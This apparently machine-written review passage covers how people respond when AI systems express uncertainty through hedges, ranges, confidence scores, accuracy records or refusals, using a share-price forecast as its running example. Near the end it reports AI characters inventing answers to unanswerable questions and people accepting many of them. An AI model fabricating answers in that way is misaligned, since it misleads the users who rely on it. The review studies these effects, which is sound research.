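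Clinicians seem to find the distinction between chance and missing knowledge useful even without the technical terms. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them about two cases that an AI prescribing system might pass to a human, one uncertain because of chance and the other because of missing knowledge. About 60% said the cases called for fundamentally different approaches. For the case involving chance, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the AI to make no recommendation. For the other case, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation. These are stated preferences, so they don't show that the clinicians would have made better decisions.

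### Telling people that nobody can know

None of these trials had an AI tell users that the outcome itself was unpredictable. The closest wording was "There is uncertainty" in Kim and colleagues' trial, but the questions had definite answers and the hedge didn't specify the source of the uncertainty. Ülkümen and colleagues studied what listeners infer from "sure" and "chance", but they used human speakers and did not measure how much listeners changed their forecasts or how certain those listeners became.

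The coin-flip experiments offer some indirect evidence. Powdthavee and colleagues seemed to stop a streak of three correct predictions from increasing sales by including a diagram of how they had distributed the predictions. The diagram showed why a good record meant nothing, which a hedge does not do. But the lesson may be harder to apply to shares, since many investors believe that someone can predict the market.

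Vague advice also leaves people to guess how strong the evidence is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations such as "Over 21" or "Under 21" from an algorithm whose workings they could not see. They seemed to use a rule of thumb rather than treat the recommendation as evidence of a specific strength. They tended to stick to their first belief, and their response depended on how confident they were in it and whether the advice agreed with it. The paper leaves the comparison between words such as "more likely" and a calibrated probability to later experiments.

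In a simple, direct test, investors would estimate the chance that a share will rise, see the same 55% forecast in one of several wordings, and then estimate again and choose how much to invest. One wording could say "I'm 55% sure", another "there is a 55% chance", and a third could add that further research would hardly change the figure. Because the probability is the same in every group, any difference in the final estimates or the amounts invested would come from the wording, and researchers could measure it without waiting to see whether the share rises.

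### When every answer carries a hedge

A common objection is that hedges turn into boilerplate. If a chatbot adds "I could be wrong" to everything, the phrase can't help anyone separate good answers from bad ones. The odds that a hedged answer is right are

odds after the hedge = odds before × (share of right answers with a hedge / share of wrong answers with a hedge)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If it hedges every answer, a hedged answer is still 80% likely to be right. If it hedges 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a hedged answer is 44% likely to be right and an unhedged one is 88% likely to be right.

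Uninformative hedges can change behaviour, although the objection is right that they don't help people tell good answers from bad ones. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random and still reduced overreliance, because people had been trusting a system that was right only half the time. A blanket hedge can correct trust that is too high overall, but with a more accurate system it mostly discourages people from using good answers.

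The problem is clearer with a chatbot that both answers factual questions and makes forecasts. Suppose 80% of its answers concern facts, of which 95% are right, and 20% predict whether a share will rise or fall, of which 55% are right. Overall, it is right 87% of the time. If every answer has the same hedge, a user who knows this overall record can only conclude that each answer has an 87% chance of being right. She will then be far too sure of the share predictions and slightly too doubtful of the factual answers.

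If the chatbot hedges only its share forecasts, she can learn to trust its factual answers at 95% and its forecasts at 55%. The same hedge on every forecast couldn't help her pick out the good ones, but it would be correct each time, since none of them deserves much more than 55%. So the objection is weaker against a repeated statement that share prices are unpredictable than against a repeated "I could be wrong".

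Even an accurate warning may become less effective with repetition. Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep appearing without good reason. Participants in their trial saw the disclaimer four times, and those in Kim and colleagues' trial saw four hedged replies, so neither trial shows what happens after months of daily use. Bo and colleagues suggest making warnings less predictable by working them into the conversation, or showing them only when errors are especially likely.

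Long replies have a similar problem. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that when a long answer contains several signs of doubt, users must still work out which ones matter for their task and what to do about them. A share analysis might hedge its figures for revenue, profit margins and interest rates, then end with a predicted price and no hedge. An investor who checked the three hedged figures would still have missed the predicted price, which was the most uncertain part.

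## Trials of ranges, confidence scores and accuracy records

Chatbots can also express doubt in numbers, by giving a range, a probability or a record of past accuracy. Numbers are less vague than "I'm not sure", and people can check them against results. The strongest evidence on how people respond comes from trials using forecasts of sporting events, which nobody can predict with confidence. In those trials, people tended to follow a forecast slightly more when it came with a range.

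### Forecasts with and without a range

Gaertig and Simmons tested ranges in 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Ten of the experiments were about upcoming basketball, baseball or football games. Participants made their own predictions and then saw a best guess from an adviser, either a statistical model or a person. Some saw only the best guess, such as 45 total points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most experiments they then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and they earned a bonus if that number was close to the actual result.

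The table shows how often people chose the adviser's number or, in two experiments, how much weight they gave it.

| What people predicted | Participants | Best guess only | With a range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball points | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| Basketball points | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Basketball points, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
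| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| Baseball hits | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Baseball hits, good or random advice | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| Football points | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| Football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Football points | 1,166 | weight of 0.30 | weight of 0.32 | No |
| US deaths from COVID-19 | 3,622 | weight of 0.48 | weight of 0.52 | Yes |
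| Other people's survey answers | 1,959 | 34.8% | about 41% | Yes |

People followed the advice more when it included a range in 11 of the 12 experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Gaertig and Simmons registered all the studies in advance, so they are unlikely to have picked out favourable results. But the effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments and 6 in the one on survey answers.

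The ranges didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. In the sixth experiment, the adviser's best guesses were random numbers between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own predictions were more accurate. Adding a "90%" range of nine hits on either side of each guess still made people choose the adviser's number more often.

The survey experiment also served as a trial of overconfident ranges. Participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. The adviser's best guess was right, 5 too high or too low, or 11 too high or too low, with each of the five versions equally likely. The 75% ranges extended 5 or 6 either side of the guess and the 95% ranges 7 to 10, so both contained the true answer only about 60% of the time. The 95% ranges were therefore more overconfident, but participants followed them as often as the 75% ranges.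 They received no feedback that could have exposed the overconfidence.

### Why a range persuades

A range may make an adviser more credible because people know that nobody can predict such things exactly. In the survey experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the same best guesses at 5.37 out of 9 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range. Their ratings of their own guesses didn't change. Accounting for participants' ratings of the adviser reduced the effect of the range from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may have rated the advice more highly once they were inclined to follow it.

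A range can also show people that their own guess is implausible. In July 2020, participants in the COVID experiment predicted what the US death toll would be three weeks later. About three quarters of their first predictions fell outside the model's range. Seeing the range raised the weight given to the model from 0.49 to 0.56 among participants whose predictions fell outside it, and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among the rest. Most guesses in the sports experiments were inside the range, which may be why the range made little difference there.

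A range that reflected the real uncertainty in a share price would be so wide that a person's guess would rarely fall outside it. In the earlier example, the investor guesses $102 and the chatbot predicts $105. A 95% range around the chatbot's forecast runs from about $86 to $124, so her guess is well inside it. If she responds like the COVID participants, the range will reassure her about her own number, and she will move less toward the chatbot's forecast than she would without the range. If she responds like most of the sports fans, she will move very slightly more.

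### Whether the extra deference does harm

Most of the extra deference in these experiments was useful. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, yet they mostly chose its number less than half the time. But when outcomes depend mostly on chance, following the model a little more barely improves accuracy. In the share example, where the best weight on the chatbot's forecast is 0.8, raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers the expected squared error from 97.05 to 96.95. By the same arithmetic, giving slightly more weight to a poor forecast would do little harm.

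More importantly, a range should make people less sure of the exact outcome. If a football total has a 75% chance of landing within 15 points of 45, it has only about a one-in-five chance of landing within 3 points. Gaertig and Simmons didn't ask participants for such probabilities, but in most of the experiments they asked how far off the model's best guesses would be on average. Of the follow-up answers they analysed, only confidence in the model or adviser changed with any consistency, and it tended to rise when people saw a range. The range may therefore have made people trust the forecaster more without making them expect larger misses.

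A range that accurately reflects the uncertainty could therefore fail to reduce people's excess confidence, even though it contains the information they need. Researchers could test this directly by showing the range to only some people, asking everyone how likely the total is to land within three points of the best guess, and comparing the two groups' answers.

### Single numbers, ranges and the kind of uncertainty

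These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that people prefer confident advisers. Gaertig and Simmons's earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), suggests an explanation. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or probabilities or called one outcome "more likely". When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that people disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably".

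A chatbot can therefore say that an outcome is uncertain without sounding unsure of itself. "There is a 55% chance of a rise" may hurt its credibility less than "I'm not sure, but the price will probably rise". A chatbot that says 55% might still lose users to one that says 80%. The students who preferred an overconfident financial adviser were comparing two people who both gave probabilities, and they liked the one whose probabilities were more extreme.

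People's preference between a single number and a range also depends on whether they think the answer is knowable. In a conference talk, *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) described a survey in which 299 people compared two forecasters. For example, one financial adviser predicted that an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other predicted $5,000 to $7,000. The more people attributed the outcome to chance, the more they favoured the adviser who gave a range (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation was 0.36 for contractors' bids and 0.35 for climate projections.

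In another of their studies, 700 people imagined hiring a stock trader. Five candidates had predicted the price of Eli Lilly shares a month ahead. One said $575, and the other four gave ranges, the narrowest $565–$585 and the widest $495–$655. Half the participants saw a chart of the investment's value, which tends to make its performance seem knowable, and half saw a chart of its relative changes, which makes it seem more random. Those who saw the relative changes preferred wider ranges, though the difference was small.

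If Eli Lilly's price varied as much as the price in the share example, the narrowest range would contain the actual price about 14% of the time and the widest about 84%. An investor who sees the market as knowable may therefore choose a forecaster whose range is usually wrong.

Rude and colleagues also asked 199 people to judge statements about two basketball games, one already played and one due that evening. For the finished game, participants thought better of people who gave narrower ranges. For the coming game, they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide. This is sensible, because a person can remember that a total was between 200 and 205 points but can't foresee it. These studies measured credibility and hiring choices, so they don't show whether participants would have moved further towards the forecasts or become surer of them.

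### Responding to wider ranges

An ideal user would give a forecast less weight if its range is wide because the forecaster lacks knowledge, but not if it is wide because of chance, since chance affects her own estimate just as much.

People don't seem to make this distinction. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, had 80 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's range. One group learned that the width of the range reflected natural variation in prices, and the other that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Only people who passed a test on the explanation could take part. Participants gave the midpoint of the range less weight as the range widened, and the explanation made no significant difference.

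A second experiment with another 80 people gave the same result. Some participants saw each range with separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for uncertainty due to natural variation and uncertainty due to missing knowledge. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, and in the latter case the median participant ignored it. Participants reduced their weight about equally for the two kinds of uncertainty, but with such small samples, Holstein and colleagues could have missed a modest difference.

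These results are consistent with the finding that 75% and 95% ranges were equally persuasive. Those two ranges came with the same best guess and expressed the same uncertainty at different levels of probability. The house-price participants saw no best guess, and a wider range meant the AI was less certain. A wide range was also more likely to include a participant's own estimate, and people changed their estimates less when it did.

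In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Stated uncertainty reduced their reliance on the AI whether it came from randomness or from gaps in the model's knowledge, but randomness reduced it more. The ideal response would be the reverse, unless the participants had information about the cases that the model lacked. If the same held for the share forecast, an investor who learned how much depends on chance would go back to her own guess, which is subject to the same chance.

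### Judging a range by the outcome

After the event, people tend to judge a range as either right or wrong. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 248 people about two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and the other a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Both statements could describe the same forecast. When the flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, participants rated the wide forecast 6.06 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.17, although a 50% range should miss half the time.

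Before the outcome was known, the width of the range had the opposite effect. In a similar experiment about a volcano, two geologists gave ranges without probabilities. About 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist had used more advanced models. After the lava had flowed further than the narrow range allowed, participants judged the wide forecast more correct. They rated the wide forecast about equally correct whether the lava stopped at its upper limit of 55 km or at 45 km.

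A chatbot could therefore gain or lose credibility without changing its forecast. Around a prediction of $105, it could give a 50% range of about $98 to $112 or a 95% range of about $86 to $124. Users who check the outcomes each month would call the narrower range wrong about half the time and the wider one about one month in 20. Those who never check may prefer the narrower range because it looks more expert. Teigen and colleagues found that stating the probabilities changed which geologist people thought was more certain, but people still marked the 50% range wrong when the outcome fell outside it.

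### Confidence displays in chatbot answers

For factual questions, a display can show a model's confidence in the whole answer or in particular parts. Villavicencio and colleagues compared both approaches in their trial with medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words shaded.

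| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Word shading significantly increased agreement with the AI, while the other two displays significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The single score lowered confidence by about as much as a hedge in words did in the trial by Kim and colleagues.

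The step-by-step scores also made people less likely to check answers. They opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Some may have felt that the display made their own checking unnecessary.

Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own estimates as the whole-answer scores and didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, so the scores were realistic but imperfect. They suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. The trial had no group that saw well-calibrated scores for the same answers, so it can't show how much overconfidence mattered.

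Highlighting worked much better when it marked real errors and people could correct them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to use a chatbot to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. They set it up to answer reliably on the first two comparisons and to make mistakes in its first reply about the third. Some participants saw doubtful measurements in red, some saw doubtful measurements in red and others in green, and some saw no colours.

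On the third comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. The colours prompted people to ask again, and the chatbot then gave better figures. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 in the group without colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so the highlighting didn't noticeably reduce it.

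Asking a second time about next month's share price only produces another forecast. The colours could also mislead, because they depended on how likely the model was to write a particular number. Those probabilities happened to be a useful guide to errors about cars. But a model asked for a forecast might be almost certain to write "$105", and the display would then mark it green, even though the price has only about a 4% chance of ending within 50 cents of $105.

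### Accuracy records

Telling people how often an AI is right can correct false expectations about it. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants tried to pick the one honest contestant out of three, saw an AI's choices and could change their own. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and only some participants were told its accuracy.

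The worst AI's advice hurt the performance of people who didn't know its accuracy, but learning that it was right only 20% of the time prevented this. The best AI improved people's performance whether or not they knew its accuracy, and they relied on it about equally in both cases. The middling AI didn't significantly change performance. Participants had assumed an accuracy close to the best AI's, which explains the pattern. Disclosing accuracy should therefore help most where people greatly overestimate it, as they may with share forecasts.

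A list of an adviser's past forecasts and results may help people judge the advice less than a single accuracy figure does. In three of their baseball experiments, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants the adviser's forecasts for 15 earlier games along with the results. This record reduced how often people followed the advice by 5 percentage points in one experiment, where the advice was good, and by 4 points in another, where it was random. The drops were similar perhaps because both records showed errors. In the third experiment, the record increased how often people followed the advice by 9 points, but those participants had no other information about how many hits a game usually has and may have used the list to learn that.

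An individual investor sees too few forecasts to judge a chatbot's skill, but a developer could test its model on thousands of past questions about many companies and months, then publish the accuracy figure. The figure should cover only share forecasts and appear next to the base rate, so that users can see whether the model beats it.

### What a score of 55% can mean

Even an accurate confidence score is easy to misread when the best possible forecast is close to 50%. Suppose a price has a 55% chance of rising, and a chatbot writes "The price will rise" with a confidence score. The score could be 55%, the chance that the statement will come true. It could also be 95%, the model's confidence that the true chance lies between 50% and 60%, or 99%, the chance that the model writes "rise" because a rise is the more likely outcome. All three numbers could be correct, but a user who sees "confidence: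 95%" will probably conclude that the price is almost certain to rise.

For a forecast of next month's share price, 55% may be the highest confidence score a well-calibrated model can give. It doesn't mean that the model has done a poor job or that a better one would reach 90%. The same score on a trivia question is a good reason to look for another source. Showing scores on a scale from 0 to 100 without explaining this difference makes a competent share forecast look incomplete.

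Users may also treat any figure above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen. Whether the price will rise is a yes-or-no question, and the investor often faces a yes-or-no decision about buying. Dietvorst also found that people tend to predict the most likely outcome, which at 55% is a rise. Once they have turned the probability into "yes", they can easily forget the 45% chance that the price won't rise. A display with a cut-off at 50%, like the one for the car measurements, would encourage this by showing a 55% forecast in the same green as a fact that is 99% certain.

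Teigen and colleagues consider a meteorologist who gives El Niño a 60% chance of occurring. They suggest that if it occurs, people may feel the forecast was on the right track but a bit too low. Yet a forecaster who says 60% when the chance is 60% has made no mistake, and the event should fail to occur four times in ten. The example is an illustration, which they didn't test. Their experiments do suggest that people sort forecasts into right and wrong, but those experiments used ranges, so the evidence that people misread probabilities near 50% is indirect.

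The misreading leads to larger errors when someone combines several forecasts. If an investor buys three unrelated shares, each with a 55% chance of rising, the chance that all three rise is only 17%. If she has read each forecast as "yes", she will expect all three to rise. A chatbot could make the odds harder to misread by writing, "In 20 months like this one, I'd expect the price to rise in about 11 and not in the other 9." It could add that similar shares usually rise about as often, so that she doesn't mistake the base rate for insight into the company.

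## Trials of systems that decline to answer

A chatbot that qualifies its forecast with a hedge, a range or a confidence score still gives a forecast. If it declined to forecast, the investor would have no number to defer to. Whether that helps depends on what she does next, since she may rely on her own view, read something into the refusal or ask a less careful source.

### Ways of declining

A chatbot can decline with or without a reason. It can also decline to name a price but still tell the investor what it knows about the odds. If she asks what her $100 share will be worth next month, it might reply in any of these ways:

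| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer that question." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't predict next month's price, because it depends on news that nobody has yet." |
| Base rate instead of a price | "I can't give you a useful single price. Similar shares rise in about 55% of months, and a $100 share ends the month between $80 and $120 about 95% of the time. A takeover bid or a profit warning would change those odds, but I can't foresee either." |

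After a bare refusal, the investor can't tell whether the chatbot lacks data, is following a company rule or was asked a question nobody can answer. The second reply gives the reason, which suggests that asking another chatbot won't help. But neither refusal changes what she already believes. Suppose she is 70% sure the price will rise, when the true chance is 55%. She would still bet too much on a rise after either refusal, and only the base-rate reply gives her a reason to lower her estimate.

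Strictly speaking, a chatbot that gives a 55% chance that a share will rise has made a forecast. It declines only to name a price or to claim to know more about the share than the base rate.

### When an AI withholds wrong predictions

Researchers who design systems that can decline to answer often assume that people who get no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. They read cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes, pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

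After three cases without AI, about half the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, and the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The table compares decisions about the conditions for which the model's prediction was withheld or would have been withheld.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
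|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments that the predictions had caused, but not the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Among clinicians who had used such tools at work, the rate of missed treatments was only about 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

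*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier study of a yes-or-no conservation task, had a more encouraging result. According to Jabbour and colleagues, it showed that deferring to people can reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Its participants saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, whereas the clinicians saw only some. An investor who asks about three shares and gets only two forecasts might similarly conclude that the third company is in trouble. A chatbot that declined to predict any share price would not create that impression.

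A blanket rule also suits share prices because nobody can reliably estimate which predictions of next month's prices will be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues could pick out the wrong predictions because they knew the patients' diagnoses, but a deployed system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. The model may not even identify the question as unanswerable, a common failure in the AbstentionBench tests.

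### Advice that follows an abstention

When a system declines some questions, this may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. Each decision had two good options and others that were clearly worse. One decision was how to invest $5,000 for three to five years without extreme ups and downs. The good options were a cheap share index fund and a mix of mostly share and bond funds, and the worse ones included putting everything into one technology company.

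Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. Everyone received advice on the first two and last two decisions. On the middle four, one group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two picked at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

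| Participants | Switched, AI had always advised | Switched, AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts, but the lower figure among non-experts could be due to chance. The experts were the people who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect did not detectably vary with how well participants had actually chosen.

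Abstention seems to have kept the experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later. The second group also found the AI's advice less demanding to deal with. Wolczynski and colleagues offer this as an explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

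The experiment measures how receptive people are to later advice, so it can't show whether abstention reduces harmful overreliance. Accepting the advice never did any harm, because it was always sound. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a useful abstaining system would withhold its weakest advice. Participants were nevertheless told that the AI would advise only when its input was highly valuable. Finally, the decisions had better and worse answers whatever the market did next, unlike a guess at next month's price.

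Withholding good advice also led to worse choices. On the four middle decisions, people whose AI sometimes abstained made a good final choice 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always received advice. Averaging the reported figures over all eight decisions gives about 85% with abstention and 84% without it for the experts, and 87% and 92% for everyone else. The experts' later gains roughly made up for the advice they had missed, while the others ended up worse off.

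Being more receptive could be harmful when the later advice is a share forecast. Suppose a chatbot declines a few questions and then predicts a share price of $112. An investor who thinks of herself as an expert might move her own estimate further towards that number than she would have without the refusals, even though they are no evidence that the chatbot can predict prices.

### How people rate refusals

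People may not give a chatbot much credit for caution. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people replies to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies included true answers, false answers and, depending on the group, zero, two or four refusals, either with or without a reason.

Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Average satisfaction with answers of both kinds was nearly two points higher than with refusals. Nahar and colleagues point out that developers who train a model on such preferences could teach it to guess at questions it should decline.

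Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction with them only when they were rare. With two refusals among the 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. An investor who asks for a share forecast every week would get refusals far more often, so even a good explanation might soon stop making them more acceptable.

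Both reasons that Nahar and colleagues tested concerned missing knowledge: the AI had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Since the questions had known answers, participants could reasonably feel that a better system would have answered them. They might react differently if told "nobody can know this yet", but the experiment did not test that reason. For a share price, "I couldn't find sufficient information" would be misleading, because it suggests that more research would produce a reliable forecast.

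Participants also judged that a system that sometimes refused gave no more accurate or confident answers than one that never did. Likewise, the self-rated experts in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues became no more confident in the AI's recommendations after it had abstained. A user who sees a chatbot decline to forecast share prices therefore might not conclude that it is more reliable when it does answer.

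In this experiment, people's overall ratings of the system were about the same whether or not it refused to answer. But people with a strong preference for definite answers favored the system that never refused, rating it 0.41 points higher out of 5. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who most want a definite answer may also be the most likely to be misled by a false one.

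These ratings are of answers to questions that the researchers chose, and participants could not take their questions elsewhere. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users of AVA, a research assistant that answers from a library of World Bank reports. These users worked in fields such as policy, development and academic research, and they could take their questions elsewhere. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests other things to ask.

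Most participants welcomed AVA's refusals to answer. One said that AVA's credibility came from not making things up, and another treated "I don't know" as a sign of a gap in the research. But one warned that if AVA kept refusing, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another described switching to Perplexity, an AI search engine, when AVA's library didn't cover a question. A third participant found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to suggest what he might have meant.

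The interviews show that some people would stop using AVA, but not how many. The interviewees had agreed to talk about AVA, so people who had already given up on it were probably underrepresented. They also used AVA for work in which an invented fact could embarrass them, so they had more reason to value caution than someone casually asking about a stock would.

AVA's refusals also differ from a refusal to predict a price because its developers could reduce them by adding reports. AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, but below 10% after Karnatak and colleagues expanded it to more than 4,000. Developers can't do the same for price predictions, which depend on news that hasn't happened yet. One interviewee kept rephrasing questions until AVA answered, which makes sense when the library may hold the right report under another name. An investor who keeps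 rephrasing a question about a share price may only find the wording that gets the chatbot to guess.

### Declining to forecast future events

None of these experiments asked people to predict something that hadn't happened yet. The closest thing to a trial of refusal on future events is the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. Its comparison group used a chatbot instructed to be helpful but to "not provide forecasts at all", though they could still ask it for background information.

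The two groups whose chatbots did forecast made smaller errors, but their chatbots also used a much better model, so the forecasts may not explain the difference. The better model could have helped by explaining what the questions meant or supplying recent figures, even without making a forecast. To isolate the effect of declining, researchers would need to give every group the same model and change only its instructions.

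The results for the dollar-rouble exchange rate fit the idea that getting no forecast is better than getting a bad one but worse than getting a fairly good one. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the overconfident one's forecast was 70% too high and the careful one's was 15% too low. Users of the overconfident assistant did worse than people whose chatbot didn't forecast, while users of the careful assistant did better. But on the US transport share index, the overconfident assistant's users did best, even though its forecast was 13% too high. Two questions are too few to show whether people would have done better with an assistant that refused to forecast.

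### Gains and losses from refusing

The main argument for refusing to answer is that a chatbot can't pull people towards a false number if it gives none. Nahar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaate and colleagues in which people put unanswerable questions to AI-generated characters. The characters invented an answer 52% of the time, and people accepted more than half of these answers. A refusal also makes it easier for people to say "I don't know" themselves, which they almost stopped doing in the film experiments once they could consult an AI. And a chatbot that never predicts share prices can't win an investor's trust through a run of lucky predictions.

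When a chatbot refuses to forecast, people lose whatever information the forecast contained. This loss is small for outcomes that depend mostly on chance, such as a share price, because even good advice can improve the forecast only slightly. A rule against forecasting therefore does the least harm for these outcomes, provided the chatbot doesn't apply it to questions that research could answer.

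The loss can be much larger when the base rate is far from what the person believes. If an investor thinks the chance of a rise is 50% and the true chance is 55%, the investor's expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than the best possible. If a patient thinks his chance of recovery is 50% and 80 in 100 similar patients recover, his expected score is 0.09 worse, a loss 36 times as large. Nobody can tell him whether he will recover, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss his prospects withholds the recovery rate, which could change his plans.

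Whether refusing does more good than harm also depends on where people go next. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 55%. Investors who accept a refusal remain 70% sure of a rise, for an expected Brier score of 0.27, while those who turn to a more confident source become 90% sure and score 0.37. If the first chatbot had answered, its somewhat overconfident forecast would have left everyone 80% sure, with a score of 0.31. Refusing then improves the average score only if fewer than 40% of investors go to the other source. The AVA interviews are too few to show whether the real share would be above or below 40%, and it probably depends on how easily people can open another chatbot.

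Giving the base rate instead of a price avoids much of this trade-off. An investor who accepts the 55% gets the best possible expected score, 0.2475, and one who ignores it is no worse off than after a refusal. An investor who receives an answer also has less reason to look elsewhere. But she may read "55%" as "yes". If she was 50% sure before she asked and becomes 80% sure, her expected score worsens from 0.25 to 0.31, and a refusal would have served her better. Which reply is better therefore depends partly on how many people misread the base rate this way, which none of these trials measured.
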